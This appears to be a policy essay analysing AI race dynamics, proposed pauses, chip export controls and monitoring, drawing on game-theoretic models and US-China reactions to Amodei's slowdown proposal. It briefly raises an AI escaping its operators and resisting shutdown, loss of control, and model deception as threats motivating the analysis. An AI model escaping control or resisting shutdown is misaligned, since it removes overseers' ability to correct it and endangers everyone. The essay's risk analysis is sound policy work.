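An AI system that escaped its operators and could resist being shut down would threaten everyone, wherever it was built. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that developers willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first, creating a risk that the least cautious developer will decide the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes could afford to train a frontier model today, so the number that could decide the outcome is much smaller than 72.

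Some rough figures are available from Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a leading country and a follower six months behind. When both race, the chance of a catastrophe in the model is 80%. That number comes from assumptions, many of them borrowed from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, so only the comparisons are useful:

| What the two countries do | Chance of catastrophe |
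|---|---|
| Both race | 80% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |

Both countries continue their safety research during a pause. If they could agree to pause for at most 12 months, the follower's refusal forfeits 2 of a possible 53 percentage points, a strategic weight of about 4%. But the leader can't pause alone for more than 12 months without being overtaken, so the refusal matters more if the two could have agreed to a longer pause. With a possible joint pause of 24 months, it forfeits 22 of 73 points, or 30%.

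All four figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country has built AI that surpasses human experts, perhaps because that country can then protect the rest. If each country's danger instead lasts until its own programme finishes, a joint 24-month pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. The follower in the model learns about safety only half as fast as the leader and must eventually go through the same dangerous period. Under this second assumption, getting the follower to take more care matters more than getting it to wait.

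### Harms that stay with the holdout's users

A chatbot that gives bad medical advice, leaks private conversations or encourages a lonely teenager's worst ideas mostly hurts the people who use it. So, as with the local disasters in the six-developer example, the holdout's weight is close to zero for the members' customers. For the world as a whole, its weight is roughly its share of users, adjusted for how careless the holdout is.

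Governments can also deal with these harms without the holdout's consent. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop its chatbot from processing Italians' data, after judging the company's answers insufficient. Such an order works less well if someone else downloads the model and offers it under another name. Competition can also spread a bad practice, for example if members copy a holdout's flattering chatbot to keep their customers.

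### What an eight-month lead buys

Suppose the members lead by eight months and slow to half speed to make their models safer. With both speeds written as fractions of the normal pace, the time until the holdout draws level is:

months until level = lead ÷ (holdout's speed − members' speed)

If the members slow to half speed, a holdout that starts eight months behind and continues at full speed gains half a month on them every month, so it catches up after 8 ÷ 0.5 = 16 months. If the holdout learns partly from the members, their slowdown slows it too. At three-quarters speed it would catch up after 8 ÷ 0.25 = 32 months, and at half speed it would never catch up.

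The members also need to know how far away the danger is. The next table gives this distance in months of progress at the members' normal pace and shows when each side would reach the danger.

| Distance from members to the danger | Members at half speed | Holdout at full speed | Holdout at three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 14 months | 19 months |
| 12 months | 24 months | 20 months | 27 months |
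| 18 months | 36 months | 26 months | 35 months |

If the members slow to half speed when a danger is six months away, they get six extra months to prepare and still reach it before the holdout. If the danger is 12 months away, the world gets eight extra months, but a holdout at full speed reaches it before the members do. A half-speed slowdown therefore suits dangers that are close. If the members don't know how close the danger is, they would do better to decide each month whether to keep going slowly, based on their lead over the holdout.

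A holdout's speed is unlikely to stay constant. Imitation gets harder as the gap narrows, because there is less left to copy. Gan builds this into the model, and rearranging the simplest version of its formula gives the time a follower needs to catch a leader that stops completely:

months until level = (lead ÷ d) × ln(1 ÷ (1 − d))

Here d is the share of the follower's progress that initially comes from the leader, and ln is the natural logarithm. If a follower is eight months behind and learns nothing from the leader, it catches up in eight months. It takes 11 months if half its progress initially comes from the leader, and 16 months if four-fifths does.

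In Gan's full model, the follower starts six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader and needs 12 months to catch up. Gan calculated the 81%, rather than measuring it, as the share that would make the six-month lag consistent with the 12-month catch-up time. Both of those figures come from the AI Futures Project.

In the model, a lead can shrink even during a joint pause, because both countries keep adding chips. A follower that broke the agreement at the start would take 12 months to catch up, compared with 8.6 months after a one-year pause and 5.7 after two years.

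### What members could do with the time

A slowdown reduces danger only if the members use the extra time, and Amodei wants them to spend that year or two on alignment research. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. That figure is also based on the AI Futures Project's judgement.

In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Hahn objects that nobody has said what researchers would have to achieve before development could resume. Without such a test, Hahn argues, a pause only postpones the problem. The members could partly meet this objection by agreeing in advance on the specific results required, such as a method that reliably detects deception in a model.

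Governments could use the time to make a later agreement possible. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that they track AI hardware, invest in ways to monitor chips, and learn more about what the strongest models can do. It also suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are and how capable their internal models have become. In *Import AI 473*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) summarises similar advice from the research institute RAND, whose strategy for the United States includes technology to verify agreements and plans for a crisis.

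Cheaper monitoring could make a pause last longer. In one of Gan's examples, a joint pause by two rivals is worth keeping for about 19 months, after which the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

The timing of a slowdown also matters. When the follower races, two of the domestic rules that Gan tests lower the leader's own risk but raise the world's: a monthly ceiling on risk, and a requirement that the models used for research lag behind the newest ones. Both take effect mainly towards the end, when AI is already very capable, so the follower can catch up at the most dangerous moment. Rules that spread the delay over the whole period avoid this. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model for research appears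 to be a small version of the lag rule.

### Chips and export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to China. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an estimate, cited in an Anthropic policy paper, that Huawei's chips would provide only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic concludes that America and its allies mainly have to avoid "squandering our advantage".

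A lag of seven or eight months seems surprisingly short given a gap of that size. Anthropic says Chinese developers keep up by smuggling chips, renting American ones in foreign data centres, and using distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If that is right, stricter enforcement would make the controls work better. Another possibility is that following takes much less computing power than leading, in which case even perfect controls might not lengthen the lag by much.

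Gan's model suggests that controls could matter a great deal during a slowdown. If the leader halts, a follower six months behind catches up in 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader, compared with 12 months if it has less. In the earlier arithmetic, controls that cut a holdout from full speed to three-quarters speed would double the time it needs to catch up, from 16 months to 32.

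Controls also make it easy for Beijing to treat a safety proposal as an attempt to hold China back, and they encourage it to build its own chips, which would make later controls useless. The United States could make the controls work more like the ozone treaty's trade ban by offering to relax them in return for a joint slowdown. If both sides went at half speed, the eight-month lead would never close. But the extra chips would help China catch up faster if it cheated. In Gan's model, deterring a follower that has as much computing power as the leader takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

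### How rivals make a developer less careful

A holdout also does damage if fear of losing to it makes the members careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of this kind of pressure. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between zero and one. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

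Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill decides the race and the less a team can gain by cutting corners.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same level of safety:

s = μ ÷ (e × n), or full safety if that comes to more than one

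When μ and e both equal 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses s = 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. Each of the five teams has less to lose by taking risks, since it would probably not win anyway.

The authors also considered teams that know their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

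| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More rivals, more enmity and more knowledge of the teams' capabilities all make the race more dangerous here. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and so does a leader that sees a strong rival close behind. But adding teams can reduce the danger in one situation, when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

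When everyone's capability is known, the leading team's safety is Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of one, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is the enmity between teams. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.8 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, and one that is 0.2 ahead chooses 0.2. So the further behind a holdout is, the less it pressures the leader to cut safety. Anthropic's closest rivals are OpenAI and Google, which have signed most of the same commitments. In this model, they add more of that pressure than DeepSeek does, unless American developers fear a Chinese victory so much more than a win by each other that the extra enmity outweighs DeepSeek's greater distance behind.

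### Later models and an experiment

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety once and can't react to one another. In two models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, rivals can respond, and information looks much more useful. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop developing a technology that could destroy both their businesses. If each can see at once that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that stopping will persuade the other to stop too. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes.

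The danger also depends on how much rivals trust each other. When each firm strongly suspects that its rival will never stop, neither stops and disaster is certain. A government that rejects every limit on AI might create the same suspicion, even if it would slow down in a crisis. Better monitoring doesn't always help, because at moderate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

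*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances steadily. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, mutual racing can't be sustained, but a more careful pattern can, in which the leader may pause above the safe level even though its rival is still catching up. The leader pauses because a disaster would end its own profits. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last. Secrecy about internal models makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices.

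Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about what one company can do. Gan models three identical developers competing for a commercial prize. Each puts half its computing power into making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one developer slows almost to a halt, the others reduce their share of computing power only from 50% to 35%, and the chance falls to 57%. A rule binding all three would lower it to 6%, so one developer slowing down alone achieves about 27% of the reduction that the rule would. The chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of developers, from 53% with two to 81% with four.

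The same model predicts that the White House Accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed. If the audits led every developer to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the developers would race harder, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. Competition among members can therefore offset part of a commitment's benefit even when there are no holdouts.

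Real people don't always behave as such models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe move that took them one step forward and an unsafe one that took them one and a half. Unsafe moves raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The results did not support the researchers' prediction that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, or their prediction that people's general taste for risk would affect their choices.

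Among 338 participants, the researchers also found that people were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent had made one. Falling behind seemed to encourage risk too, though that result depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. They had not planned these tests, and a player in an experiment has far less at stake than the head of an AI company. Still, the finding about copying is somewhat encouraging, because people who imitate a rival's recklessness may also imitate its care.

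### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

Leavy calls slowing down "an act of painful self-sabotage" and sees two ways to win the AI race. One is to produce the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and the other is to reach superintelligence first. China already leads in open-weight models, and Leavy thinks Amodei's proposed inspections and tests would hold America back in both contests. President Donald Trump reacted similarly to Amodei's essay, posting that whoever wins AI wins.

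Other sceptics doubt that any agreement could hold. The Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that a moratorium would need the cooperation of "every government and every firm in the computer industry", and that nobody could enforce it against a large state that refused. Gordon Goldstein, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks that China is unlikely to join and that the American lead may not last, because it rests mainly on computing power that China is determined to match. Hahn argues that rivalry makes compliance irrational for both countries.

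These are good arguments against a long unilateral stop, but a modest slowdown would give up much less of the lead. If every American developer delayed its next model by six weeks, as Anthropic is doing, and no Chinese developer slowed at all, the delay would use up about 1.4 months of an eight-month lead. In Gan's model of two countries, the leader can stay ahead indefinitely by putting 0.86% of its computing power into capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. That result is probably too optimistic, since it assumes the follower's own research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same level.

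The year or two that Amodei wants, however, is longer than the whole American lead. The United States could take that long without falling behind only if Chinese progress slowed too, because there was less to copy, chip controls worked, or Beijing agreed to slow down. Amodei has argued for both tighter controls and eventual cooperation with China, which has made his proposal easy for Beijing to attack.

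*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry saw Amodei's essay as more evidence that America wants "technological hegemony" in AI. Technology commentator Xiang Ligang, quoted in the state newspaper *Global Times*, pointed out that Amodei admits he will need China's cooperation even as he tries to widen America's lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Fudan University's analysis of Anthropic's earlier call for a pause raised similar doubts. Anthropic had filed to go public three days before that call and released two new models five days after it.

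Despite suspicion of Anthropic, Chinese officials have been preparing for some of the same AI risks, including loss of control, according to the Straits Times. In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could produce goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

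The *Qiushi* essay may express only the journal's view, and it does not call for slowing down. Chinese companies aren't acting as if it did. Zhipu AI wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese developers now expect AI to match humans but don't yet take seriously AI that far surpasses humans. Someone with that outlook would worry about accidents and misuse but see less reason for a pause.

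Trump has changed his position on working with China on AI safety, or at least his tone. In early October, he rejected this despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, he said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's short account of the meeting adds little detail, and neither government has announced a limit on how fast AI may advance.

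Continuations' blog post *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* makes a more specific proposal, a US-China cap on the electrical capacity of new data centres. The largest data centres are visible from space and give off a lot of heat, so each country could count the other's. Both would also benefit in ways unrelated to safety, since China could build up demand at home and the United States could repair its energy policy. A cap would not reveal what happens inside the buildings or stop researchers from finding ways to do more with the chips they have, but those gaps matter less if the aim is only to slow both countries down.

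### What evidence would settle the dispute

The most useful fact to establish is how much Chinese progress depends on American progress. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview partly tests this. If Chinese developers take much longer to match it than to match models that anyone could buy access to, they probably rely on studying or distilling American models, and an American slowdown would slow them too. If they match it just as quickly, they can advance on their own, and the 16-month calculation is closer to the truth than the 32-month one. Researchers would have to allow for changes in China's chip supply over the same period.

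Beijing's intentions are harder to measure, and essays and summit statements are weak evidence because they are easy to make. China would give better evidence by limiting what its own companies may do with unreleased models, telling the United States about its largest data centres, or stopping a developer from publishing a dangerous model. The United States could show it is serious by offering to relax some chip controls in exchange. If it made a fair offer with reliable inspections and China still refused, the sceptics' case would be much stronger.

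The danger also depends on how much harm a temporary Chinese lead would do. In Gan's two-country model, if the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower secretly keeps going, the follower passes the point where the leader stopped. But the leader restarts, overtakes it and still reaches expert-beating AI first, in month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead is then a disaster only if it can be used decisively, such as to disable the leader's data centres. Governments would learn more about the danger of slowing down from military tests of whether slightly better AI gives one side such an advantage than from another estimate of the lag.
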